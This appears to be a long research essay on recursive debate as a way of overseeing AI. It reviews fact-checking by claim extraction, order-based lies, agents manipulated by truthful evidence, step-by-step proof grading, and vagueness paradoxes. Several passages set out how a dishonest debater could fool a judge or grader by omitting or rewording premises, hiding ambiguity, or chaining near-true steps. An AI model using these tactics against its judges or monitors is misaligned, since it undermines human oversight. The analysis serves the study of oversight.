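This comes close to testing recursive debate's assumption that a correct verdict on a small claim would survive the addition of its context. Four methods extracted the claims from Microsoft Copilot's answers. Adding context changed the verdict on 11.5 to 13.5% of claims, depending on the method and the search engine. For another 7 to 10%, both versions passed, but the evidence found for the short version did not support the full one. For example, a page about a building architect named Miller would confirm that "Miller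 has been described as an architect", although the original sentence was about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.

Some of these changes probably came from differences in what the searches returned. On the other hand, the figure looks too low because the context went back only five sentences and nobody had written the claims to mislead. A dishonest debater would look for the one claim in eight whose verdict depends on what the judge can't see.

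Claimify, the extraction system that Metropolitansky and Larson built, also drops any sentence whose meaning readers would probably dispute even in context. One example is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, the system can resolve the ambiguity and keep the sentence. If the context only describes both as environmental pioneers, the system drops it. A fact-checker can leave a sentence unscored, but a debate has to end with a winner, and a debater may have made the disputed sentence unclear on purpose.

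### True events in a false order

Better wording of single claims does little when the falsehood lies in how the claims relate to each other. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test of this called MontageLie. In simplified form, their opening example has these true events, in this order:

1. Mike was violent towards Amy.
2. Amy left Mike.
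3. Amy went out with John.

The false account moves the last event to the front:

1. Amy went out with John.
2. Mike was violent towards Amy.
3. Amy left Mike.

Every sentence in the false account is true, but together they make Amy's outing with John look like the cause of the violence. A fact-checker would find something false only if a rewriter stated the implied order of events in a claim, such as "Mike was violent towards Amy after Amy went out with John". Giving everyone a full name would not be enough.

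The test contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, and the original texts, which average about 4,200 words. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events. The researchers shuffled the events, and the model rewrote them one at a time, as though they had happened in the new order. The researchers graded each lie's difficulty by the share of event pairs in the wrong order. The easiest lies reverse 80 to 90% of the pairs and the hardest 5 to 15%. The false account of Amy and Mike reverses two of its three pairs. A story of five events has ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses 10% of them, which is enough for a lie of the hardest kind. People who reviewed 200 of the lies found that nearly all kept the events intact while changing the meaning of the story.

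A fact-checker's score on the test is roughly the chance that it rates a true summary above a false one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Method | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, fact by fact, with GPT-4o mini | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini reading the whole summary | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
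| DoveScore, facts and their order, with GPT-4o mini | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing. The same model did about 14 points better when it compared the whole summary with the whole source, so splitting the text had removed information that the model could use. Splitting can't be the only problem, though, because the model still did poorly with the whole text. These were small models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better with the whole text. But a better model would not fix the fact-by-fact method, because even a perfect judge would approve each of the three sentences about Amy and Mike.

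DoveScore is the repair that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from descriptions, which have no place in time, and checks each of them against the source. It then compares the order of the true events in the summary with their order in the source:

score = α × S_E × S_O + (1 − α) × S_D

Here S_E is the share of events that are true, S_O is one minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order, S_D is the share of descriptions that are true, and α is the share of facts that are events. For the false account of Amy and Mike, S_E is 1, S_O is 1/3 and α is 1, so the score is 0.33, while its FActScore would be perfect. But if the liar adds three true descriptions, such as each person's job, α falls to 1/2 and the score rises to 0.67, although the story is just as misleading.

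DoveScore beat reading the whole summary by only about one point on average, and it did slightly worse on the hardest lies. It also covers only one relation between facts, while an account can also mislead about causes, motives or comparisons. Even a list of 20 claims has 190 pairs to consider.

An opponent makes this search much easier. An honest debater who knows the story can point out that the violence came before the outing with John, one short claim that a judge can check. But the rules must let the debater raise it. The extra question in meta-debate allows this, which would be impossible in a debate that can only recurse into the three existing sentences.

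### When the judge sees every claim

The problem remains even when the judge sees all the claims at once. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language-model configurations six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asked for a short summary. They then repeated the request with an institutional goal, such as encouraging people to buy a financial product. The models still included more than 98% of the facts on each side, but the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by about 11 percentage points on average. The wording also shifted. In one illustration, a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". A check that every fact is present and correct would miss both changes.

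Judging one claim at a time has an advantage here, because a judge who never sees the list cannot be swayed by its order, though they would still see the word "just". Order should make no difference in a list of costs and benefits, but the judge needs it to understand what happened in the story of Amy and Mike.

Judges can also supply a false connection. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sets of truthful social-media posts that together suggested a rumour, though no single post established it. Of 1,090 rumours about six news events, 12 of the models accepted more than 65%. In one example, from the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, some posts placed a police officer at the scene near the start and a later one reported the officer's death. A model concluded that the officer was the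 first victim, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths.

Another model then reviewed all the posts, along with reports from five models that had already read them. It still accepted 58 to 70% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. This shows that a judge can see every claim and still fail to notice that the claims don't support the conclusion. It doesn't test debate, because there was no opponent to point out that the order of the deaths was missing.

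Hu and colleagues had some success with a more specific question. Their monitor assesses whether each post would establish the rumour if accurate, or would only make it more plausible. It raises a warning when the posts strongly promote a claim that none of them establishes. Giving models this assessment along with the posts raised the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The monitor examines one post at a time, as a judge in recursive debate examines one step, but it assesses support instead of truth. It can also cast doubt on sound conclusions, because several posts can together establish a claim that none establishes alone. Only 39% of the collections about claims that were not rumours contained a post that settled the matter.

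## Mathematical proofs checked step by step

Mathematical proofs should be well suited to judging one step at a time, provided the judge also sees the assumptions each step relies on, because a valid deduction stays valid whatever else the proof contains. Some of those assumptions may have been made much earlier, so proof-checking programs attach them to every step. When language models grade proofs written in ordinary English, someone has to choose which earlier lines to include with each step, and the grades depend a good deal on that choice.

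### The proof that 1 = 2

A well-known false proof runs as follows:

1. Let a and b be equal, non-zero numbers, so a = b.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factor both sides: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
5. Divide both sides by a − b: a + b = b.
6. Since a = b, this means 2b = b.
7. Divide both sides by b: 2 = 1.

The mistake is in line 5, which divides by a − b. Line 1 makes a − b equal to zero, and division by zero is undefined. But a judge who sees only lines 4 and 5 would see that line 5 cancels a common factor, which is routine in school algebra.

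Suppose instead that a and b are different numbers and that a² − b² = ab − b². Lines 4 and 5 read the same as before but are now valid, and a + b = b gives the true conclusion that a = 0. Because the two lines are identical in both proofs, a judge who gives them the same verdict each time will either accept the false proof or, by objecting that a − b might be zero, reject the sound one.

With its missing condition included, the step is: if (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b) and a ≠ b, then a + b = b. This inference is valid in any proof. The sound proof assumes that a ≠ b, but the false proof assumes that a = b.

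### How a proof checker supplies the context

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write proofs in a formal language. A small part of it, the kernel, checks every inference. Logicians write the kind of statement it checks as

Γ ⊢ φ

which means that the conclusion φ follows from the list of assumptions Γ. At line 5 of the false proof, the task would be

a = b, (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b) ⊢ a + b = b

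Lean's rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the two products are equal and a proof that the factor is not zero. Here the assumptions make the factor, a − b, equal to zero, so nobody can supply the second proof, and line 5 fails. In the sound version, the assumptions include a ≠ b, so the step passes.

Lean treats all other context the same way. A library theorem comes with conditions, and anyone who uses it has to prove that they hold. Each symbol has one definition. Later steps can use an earlier result only in the exact form that was proved, so nobody can prove a weak claim and then use a stronger one, as the dishonest debater did with the iceberg.

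Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) write in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that formal proofs are easy to check because each step has only one interpretation and each part of the proof states its own premises and conclusion. If every step passes and the proof checker's kernel has no bug, the theorem follows from the axioms, however long the proof is. The kernel can check each step without information about where the proof is heading, just as the judge of a long computation could check one transition after reading the whole state before it.

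### What the formal statement means

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal theorem is the one people had in mind. Division by zero, for example, is undefined in ordinary mathematics, but Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, sets the result to 0 because a function in Lean must return a value for every input. The false proof still fails, since the cancelling rule requires a non-zero factor, but the convention changes what some statements mean. In Lean, one can prove that the equation 1/x = 0 has a real solution, x = 0. In ordinary mathematics, the equation has no solution. A reader who doesn't know the convention will therefore misunderstand the theorem, even though every step of the Lean proof is correct.

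A 2026 result also shows why people need to read the statement of a computer-checked theorem. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and a computer checked it, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). The theorem is that such a blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It does not cover a fluid with no force acting on it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of that case in November, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). A proof checker can accept both theorems, but a person has to read the statement and definitions in a file to know which one it proves, though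 this is far less work than reading the proof.

It also matters who writes the statement. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a survey of methods for checking the reasoning of language models, notes that even in the most rigorous method it covers, a language model writes the formal statements. Lean checks the proofs of those statements, but not whether the statements cover every case they should. *FormalProofBench* (2026) instead pairs each problem in English with a fixed Lean statement, so the model under test supplies only the proof.

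Individual steps can also differ from their formal versions. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each step of a proof both as an English sentence and as Lean code, without seeing Lean's response. Lean's result for the code became the label for the sentence, after another model had tried to separate mathematical mistakes from coding slips. Claude Opus 5 then read 100 of the proofs in English, without the labels, and gave a usable answer for 99. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect.

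The code often failed even though the mathematics was sound, so the researchers discarded proofs whose first failure seemed to come from the code. Even so, in each of the two largest remaining classes of supposed mathematical error, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. A pass from Lean was good evidence that the English proof was right, but a failure was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

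### How much of the proof to show a grader

Many proofs are never checked by a proof assistant. Barkallah and colleagues note that formal libraries still lack much of modern mathematics, and that formalizing research can take experts months or years even with AI help. *ProofGap* (2026) cites a finding that several models that wrote many fully correct proofs in English almost never produced formal proofs for the same problems. The Navier–Stokes proof suggests that formalization is getting easier for the strongest systems. Still, language models that read English do much of the checking, and their designers have to choose how much of the proof to show with each step.

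The idea of showing a grader only the premises that a step uses goes back to *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023). In that study, GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, worked on arithmetic, dates and simple word puzzles. It numbered the facts in a question, then wrote a solution in which each step cited the numbers of the facts and earlier steps it relied on. GPT-3.5 also served as the grader, checking each step separately.

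| What the grader saw | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution at once | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step and everything before it | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step and the premises it cites | 85% | 54% | 69% |

The model approved nearly everything when it read the whole solution. Removing irrelevant lines raised its average accuracy by 12 percentage points. However, the instructions for grading single steps included one worked example, and without it the premises-only method's accuracy fell to 53%, so the example mattered at least as much as the choice of context. Premises-only grading also gave no advantage in a puzzle about joining the last letters of a list of words, where each step depends on all the earlier ones.

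Barkallah and colleagues also included the step alone in a comparison using a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini. They used *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark from Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) in which experts labeled all 1,860 steps in 200 AI-written solutions to olympiad and university competition problems. A grader that saw only the problem and one step did worst, finding fewer of the wrong steps than a grader that also saw the rest of the solution. A larger share of the steps it flagged were also correct. This held however many runs the researchers combined.

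Showing the grader the whole solution while asking about one step at a time led it to raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. It needed six runs, or about 56 model calls per solution, to find as many wrong steps as a single call that graded the entire solution, so dividing the work into many small questions did not alone improve grading.

The best results came from what Barkallah and colleagues call pseudo-formalization, in which a model first rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, conclusion and proof stated in English. A grader then reads one module at a time, together with the assumptions it inherits and the results it cites, and must check that the conditions of each cited result hold. On the false proof, the grader would see a = b and would have to check whether a − b can be zero. With eight runs combined, pseudo-formalization and the single-call grader each found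 around 90% of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalization flagged 28% fewer sound steps.

One solution to an olympiad problem shows how stating a step's premises helps a grader check it. The solution first proved that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later part took this to mean that all the non-zero numbers in S have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and contains numbers of both signs. The grader caught the mistake without rereading the rest of the solution once the earlier result appeared, exactly as proved, next to the later argument.

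The grader need not read more per module as the proof gets longer. If each premise list, conclusion and module proof has at most L characters, and assumptions nest at most D levels deep, the grader never has to read more than L(L + D + 1) characters at once. As solutions got longer in the experiment, the amount of text per module stayed about the same. But the bound assumes that somebody can divide the proof into short modules.

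The module verdicts were useful only to a model that could check them against the full solution. After the grader had finished, another call to the model compared each reported error with the original solution and discarded those that the rewriting had introduced. It could also add errors that the grader had missed. When the researchers removed this check and simply carried the grader's reports over to the original steps, the method did worse than the single-call grader.

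### Steps that inherit an error

A grader who checks one step against its premises also has to know what to say when a premise is false. Consider three lines from a solution:

1. Twelve boxes of six eggs hold 74 eggs.
2. So half of the boxes hold 37 eggs.
3. At £2 a box, the twelve boxes cost £24.

Line 1 is wrong, since 12 × 6 = 72. The division in line 2 is correct, but it starts from line 1's wrong number. Line 3 is right and doesn't depend on the other two. In recursive debate, a judge would answer "yes" when asked whether line 1 supports line 2, and "no" when asked whether line 2 is true. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes how a single wrong assertion can leave everything after it "locally valid but globally unsound".

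Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, separate the two kinds of mistake. They call line 1 a native error, because the step is wrong in itself, and line 2 an accumulation error, because it is sound in itself but inherits an error from a premise. Their method has these stages:

1. A model reads the solution and lists the premises of each step, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps from which one can verify it.
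2. The model checks the mathematics of each step in isolation.
3. The model checks whether each step is logically consistent with its premises.
4. A program follows the links between steps and marks any otherwise correct step that rests on a wrong one.

Their test set contains 607 solutions to school and competition problems. Some reached the right answer, some reached a wrong one, and GPT-4o had inserted errors into the rest. OpenAI's o1-preview labeled the steps. The researchers checked 71 samples, about a tenth of the data, by hand and found four discrepancies in the premises and five in the error labels. Of the 1,505 wrong steps, 741 were wrong only because they relied on earlier errors.

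Llama 3.1 70B identified more than 96% of the premises in problems from each of the four sources, and GPT-4o identified 90 to 94%. The models also listed many unnecessary premises, but these do little harm, whereas a missing premise can make a sound step impossible to verify. Asking about each pair of steps separately took more computation and produced less precise lists.

Mukherjee and colleagues put the gain from checking steps under their premises at 6 to 16 percentage points. The results for single models vary more widely. Qwen 2.5 72B gained 17 points on one set of school problems, while the smallest Llama model lost 5 on competition problems. The breakdown for school problems with wrong final answers shows where the gain came from:

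| Model and context | Correct steps recognized | Native errors recognized | Inherited errors recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, everything before the step | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, everything before the step | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

The largest improvement is in detecting inherited errors, which the program finds by following links. A model that sees everything has to tell inherited errors from native ones itself, while looking for native errors in the same answer. The comparison therefore changes both how much the model sees and how the work is divided, so only part of the gain can come from hiding irrelevant lines. The smaller improvement in detecting native errors is better evidence that a narrower view helps, although the premises-only method also used separate questions for mathematics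 and logic.

Premises-only grading also made models more likely to find fault with sound work. On competition problems with right answers, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 78%, and GPT-4o's from 99% to 92%. A dishonest critic in a debate could exploit this by attacking sound steps. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that models were better at spotting inserted errors than naturally occurring ones, so tests built from inserted errors probably overstate the graders' accuracy.

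### Dropping doubtful claims

If a grader accepts an earlier claim without question, one false claim can make many later steps look sound. ARES, the method of You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, shows the grader only claims that have already survived checking. Where the grader is unsure, the claim survives in some runs and not in others:

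1. Start with the facts given in the question.
2. Ask a model for the probability that the claims kept so far entail the next claim.
3. Keep the new claim with that probability, so that a claim rated 0.8 stays in about 80% of runs.
4. Continue to the end of the solution, then repeat the process many times and average each claim's ratings.

In symbols, the score of the k-th derived claim is

τ_k = (1/N) Σᵢ E(Kᵢ, C_k)

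where N is the number of runs, Kᵢ is the set of claims kept in run i before the k-th, C_k is the claim itself, and E is the model's estimate of how probably the first entails the second. This carries doubt about a premise forward to the steps that use it, which matters when small doubts add up over many steps.

An example from the paper uses made-up symbols and rules for deriving one from another. The solution correctly derived AZ, then used a nonexistent rule to get from AZ to SG and a real rule to get from SG to C6. A grader shown all the earlier claims was certain that the last step was right, because SG was among them. A grader shown only the given facts wrongly rejected an earlier step, because that step relied on a derived result. ARES dropped the false claim about SG and gave the last step a score of 0.

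The method comes with a statistical guarantee. For m derived claims, if

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

then with probability at least 1 − δ every score is within ε of its exact value. Ten claims, an error of at most 0.1 and a confidence of 90% require 265 runs. The exact value is only what the model's own estimates imply, however. If the model thinks that a bad inference is good, more runs will give a more precise version of the wrong score.

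With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, ARES scored 0.90 on the artificial rule problems, against 0.63 for the next best method, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. It stayed at 0.89 or above on solutions up to 50 steps long, while the others fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. On two collections of ordinary model-written reasoning, it had almost no advantage (0.64 against 0.64, and 0.71 against 0.70). With the much smaller Qwen3-4B as the grader, simpler methods beat ARES on both collections. The researchers attribute this to errors spreading less in those collections and to annotators not always marking inherited errors. The careful treatment of earlier claims therefore has strong support only where long chains of inherited errors are common.

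### Benchmarks with different rules and harder proofs

Whether a judgement of one step counts as correct also depends on the benchmark's rules. For the lines about eggs, three sets of rules give these labels:

| | 12 boxes hold 74 eggs | Half hold 37 | The boxes cost £24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Native error | Inherited error | Correct |
| Pandit and colleagues | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
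| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues label every step after the first failure incorrect, even if it doesn't depend on that failure. Under the rules of *Hard2Verify*, a grader who sees a step alone cannot reliably get the second label right, because the step doesn't show that 74 is wrong. This rule must account for part of the poor results for isolated steps in the comparison by Barkallah and colleagues. In a recursive debate, the judge would not need to reject the second line, because an honest debater would direct the debate to the first.

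Pandit and colleagues also found that weak graders fail by accepting almost every step. They averaged the share of correct steps that a grader accepted and the share of wrong steps that it caught, so random guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 87% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54%. An analysis of one mid-sized model's mistakes showed that it tended to accept partial arguments. In one example, a proof split into cases for odd and even numbers but handled only the odd case. The model accepted the step, even though the gap could be noticed without the surrounding proof.

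A proof is correct only if every step is correct, which also makes it fragile when debated in terms of probabilities. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct at every step.

Newer models do well but not perfectly. In tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85.5% at deciding whether a *Hard2Verify* solution contained any error. GPT-5 had scored 89.7% a year earlier with a different prompt, so little can be concluded about progress from these scores. On their own newer benchmark of 200 proofs, four commercial models labeled every step correctly in 72 to 80% of proofs. All four mislabeled at least one step in the same 26 proofs. Given what the audit found, some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the benchmark's labels.

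Their results also show that formal checking can improve graders that are given no formal code. The score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on *Hard2Verify* rose from 37% to 73% after training on English steps labeled by Lean. The same amount of training on steps labeled by people raised it to 63%.

Errors in research mathematics are harder to find. Barkallah and colleagues tested graders on papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even after eight runs, pseudo-formalization and the single-call grader each missed roughly 40% of the known errors. On 16 AI-written proofs that mathematicians had refereed, a single run with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with pseudo-formalization and 54% without it. The share of false alarms was about the same.

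Some failures occur even when the grader has the full context. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that a model reading whole proofs caught 8 of 10 invalid ones. The two it missed contained false mathematics that looked rigorous and came from areas outside the model's knowledge. To reject such a step, a grader needs knowledge of the field more than it needs the earlier lines. Strict step-by-step checking also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs.

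*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests graders on proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, evaluated 20 models and found considerable room for improvement. They also present a method for generating false proofs designed to fool a grader. Such proofs are closer than honest mistakes to what a dishonest debater would write.

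### Who chooses the premises

In the experiments by Ling and colleagues, the model being graded cited the premises for its own steps, and mistakes in these citations caused the grader to reject sound steps. In one question, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less fell in April. The model correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April, but the grader rejected the step because the model had cited only the fact about April.

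A citation can also fail to resolve an ambiguity. In another question, Melanie had 10 quarters and 17 pennies, then received more pennies from her parents, and the model had to work out how many pennies she had. The model converted the quarters into 250 cents and said she began with 267 pennies. It cited only the line about her original coins, and the grader did not notice that "pennies" meant coins, not an amount of money.

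A dishonest author would choose premises more carefully, but this doesn't help against a strict checker, because removing premises never makes an invalid deduction valid. People who write Lean proofs routinely choose their own premises. If the false proof cites only line 4 in support of line 5, Lean still requires a proof that a − b is not zero. A language model that accepts familiar steps is less safe. It may accept the division if it isn't shown line 1, so a dishonest author has a reason to leave that line out.

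An author can also cheat by rewording a premise. For example, an author who has proved that S never contains both d and −d could cite this as "all non-zero numbers in S have the same sign", and the next step would then be valid. Copying premises exactly from where the proof established them prevents this. Lean does so automatically, but a model that writes summaries might not.

Letting someone other than the proof's author choose the premises removes the author's control but adds another source of error. Mukherjee and colleagues had the grading model find the premises itself, and three of the stronger models did about as well with their own lists as with the reference lists. In pseudo-formalization, the rewriting model sets the premises. Its instructions forbid it to repair the proof, since a silent repair would let a false proof pass. Another model call compares each rewritten part with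 the original, but if it still finds a discrepancy after three attempts, the process continues anyway. These experiments mostly measured honest mistakes, not premises chosen to deceive the grader.

In a debate, the opponent can supply what the author left out. For the false proof, the opponent only needs to say, "Line 1 sets a = b, so a − b is zero." The judge then needs line 1 as well as lines 4 and 5, and must be able to confirm that the opponent quoted line 1 correctly.

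## The heap and the lottery: near-certain steps with a false conclusion

Lean rejects the false proof that 1 = 2 because one of its steps fails. But philosophers have long known of arguments in which every inference is valid and every premise looks true on its own, yet the conclusion is plainly false. The oldest is the heap paradox, or sorites (from *soros*, Greek for heap). Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a 4th-century BC philosopher, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*.

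### Ten thousand grains

The argument starts from a large heap and takes away one grain at a time:

- 10,000 grains make a heap.
- If 10,000 grains make a heap, so do 9,999.
- If 9,999 grains make a heap, so do 9,998.
- …
- If 1 grain makes a heap, so do 0.
- Therefore 0 grains make a heap.

The first line is followed by 10,000 conditionals of the form "if n grains make a heap, so do n − 1". The only rule of inference is modus ponens, which lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B".

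A judge would accept any one of the conditionals on its own. Taking one grain from 7,000 leaves a heap. Three grains aren't a heap, so removing one can't turn a heap into a non-heap. The judge may be unsure whether 120 grains make a heap, but is unlikely to say that 120 do and 119 don't. Philosophers call this feature of vague words tolerance. If a vague word applies to one thing, it seems to apply to anything that differs very slightly from it.

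Suppose two debaters dispute the heap argument by repeatedly halving it, as they would a long computation. The dishonest debater claims that if 10,000 grains make a heap, so do 0, which any judge would reject immediately. But the debaters split this into "if 10,000 do, so do 5,000" and "if 5,000 do, so do 0", and the honest debater disputes the second half. After at most 14 halvings, they reach a claim about removing a single grain, which the judge can't fault and so accepts. Halving exposed the error in the computation, but here it keeps the judge from rejecting a false claim.

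### Four views of a single conditional

In *Vagueness*, Timothy Williamson (1994) defends the view that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. On this view, "heap" has a sharp boundary, so removing one particular grain turns a heap into something that is not a heap. Exactly one conditional is therefore false, but nobody can know which. If the smallest heap has 137 grains, the false conditional is "if 137 grains make a heap, so do 136". A judge who accepts all 10,000 conditionals judges 9,999 of them correctly, but the one mistake is enough for the argument to reach a false conclusion.

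Williamson explains the ignorance by a margin for error. We can know that a pile is a heap only if piles one grain smaller are heaps too, so we cannot know that the smallest heap is one. This limit applies to debaters as well as the judge, so an honest debater can be certain that the argument contains a false step and still have no way to find it. The same thing happens with deliberately obfuscated arguments.

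The view keeps ordinary logic, in which every statement is true or false, and Williamson's *Précis of "Vagueness"* (1997) counts this as a large advantage over its rivals. Watson (2026) gives two common objections to the view. It denies tolerance, which some philosophers regard as part of understanding the word, and it puts sharp boundaries between heaps and non-heaps or boys and men. Explaining why nobody could find these boundaries does not show that they exist, and *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (2021) describes them as something the view postulates, whether or not we could locate them.

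*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) sets out supervaluationism, which treats vagueness as a gap in meaning. There are many acceptable ways to make "heap" precise, and a statement is true if it is true on all of them and false if it is false on all of them. Suppose there are 100 ways, which put the smallest heap at 101, 102 and so on up to 200 grains. "If 150 grains make a heap, so do 149" is false on one of these and true on the other 99, so it is neither true nor false. But each way has a cut-off, so "at least one conditional of this form is false" is true on all 100, and therefore true, even though no single conditional is false on all 100.

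Many people find that hard to accept. Fine thinks the general premise is attractive partly because any particular cut-off looks arbitrary, and points out that this has nothing to do with vagueness. For example, "If n straws do not break a camel's back, neither do n + 1" is also tempting, although loading a camel one straw at a time would show that it is false for a particular n.

On this view, a judge who must answer "true" or "false" has no correct answer for 100 of the steps. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, defends supervaluationism and advises against reasoning from a premise unless it is true on every way of making it precise. A judge who followed this advice would stop the argument at the borderline cases, but would first have to recognise them, and the line between clear and borderline heaps is itself unclear.

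Dorothy Edgington argues that each borderline conditional falls slightly short of full truth. Keefe explains that Edgington gives each statement a "verity", a degree of closeness to clear truth between 0 and 1, and that verities combine as probabilities do. As an aid to understanding, Edgington suggests thinking of a verity as the share of precise meanings on which a statement is true. If each conditional in the example above just denies that n grains make a heap while n − 1 do not, the 100 borderline conditionals each have a verity of 0.99. Their shortfalls of 0.01 add up to 1, which is enough to take the argument from a fully true first line to a wholly false conclusion. A judge who rounds each 0.99 up to "true" discards the only sign that the steps can lead to a false conclusion.

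Decock and Douven (2017) note that Edgington does not explain where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities, and try to derive them from how our concepts relate to one another. Keefe's objection is more damaging. Someone can replace all 10,000 conditionals with the single premise that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Most people find this premise as convincing as any of its instances, yet its verity is 0 on Edgington's theory. Edgington regards the long version as basic. Keefe replies that people accept an arbitrary instance for a general reason, that one grain is too little to matter, and that this reason supports the general premise directly. If Keefe is right, a judge's feeling that a vague premise is nearly true is poor evidence that it is, and a short argument can go as badly wrong as a long one.

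Some philosophers think the judge makes no mistake about any single step. Hans Kamp proposed that each conditional is true in its own context, which consists of the statements accepted so far. Diana Raffman added that a speaker going through the series will at some point switch from "heap" to "not a heap" and will then reclassify the previous pile as well, so the speaker never puts a boundary between two neighbours. On this account the fault lies in combining verdicts that hold in different contexts, much as the iceberg argument combined two meanings, though here nobody need be dishonest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that Raffman explains what speakers do but not the paradox itself, which concerns numbers of grains whether or not anyone classifies them.

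### A lottery and a preface

The lottery paradox, from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, contains no vague words, so vagueness can't be the only source of the trouble seen in the heap. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Suppose it is reasonable to accept any claim that is more than 99% likely. "Ticket 1 will not win" is 99.9% likely, so we accept it, and we accept the same claim about each of the other tickets. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, but we know that one will.

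A stricter standard for accepting each step doesn't help, because every step can still meet it if the lottery has more tickets. Edgington (1995) uses a million tickets in *The Logic of Uncertainty*. More context doesn't help either, because even a judge who knows everything about the lottery before the draw gives each ticket the same chance.

The step passes both checks a judge can make, because each of the 1,000 subclaims is very probably true and together they imply the conclusion. As with the heap, the broader claims are easier to reject than the narrow ones. The claim that no ticket from 1 to 500 will win is only 50% likely to be true, while an honest debater who has to dispute the claim about a single ticket will almost certainly be wrong.

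Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) describes the same pattern in ordinary scholarship. An author believes every statement in a new book. Readers have found errors in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. Each belief is reasonable, but they cannot all be true. Makinson quotes the preface to R. L. Wilder's *Introduction to the Foundations of Mathematics*, which thanks colleagues for their advice and takes the blame for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein".

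Makinson tentatively answers that each belief can be rational even if the whole set is not. He admits that this has an unwelcome result, since an author who wants a rational set of beliefs would have to change some of them even though there is nothing wrong with any one. Edgington avoids this by treating belief as a matter of degree. The author is slightly unsure of every statement, and the doubts add up. This explains why joining two beliefs seems harmless while joining thousands is not. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson 2012) later partly rehabilitates the joining of conclusions as a "lossy" rule.

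### How fast doubts add up

The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how much can be lost. Let the uncertainty of a statement, u, be the probability that it is false. If premises A₁, …, Aₙ together imply a conclusion C, then

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ)

The proof takes three steps:

1. The argument is valid, so whenever C is false at least one premise is false.
2. The probability that C is false is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false.
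3. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. (Adding them counts any overlap more than once.) This is the union bound.

Edgington illustrates the third step with a matchbox. Two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 times as long as the box, have to lie lengthwise in it. Since their lengths add up to 1.7 box lengths, they must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, if two statements have probabilities of 90% and 80%, the probability that both are true is at least 70%.

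| Premises | Probability of each | Guaranteed probability of the conclusion | Chance that all premises are true, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 0% | 35% |
| 20 | 99% | 80% | 82% |
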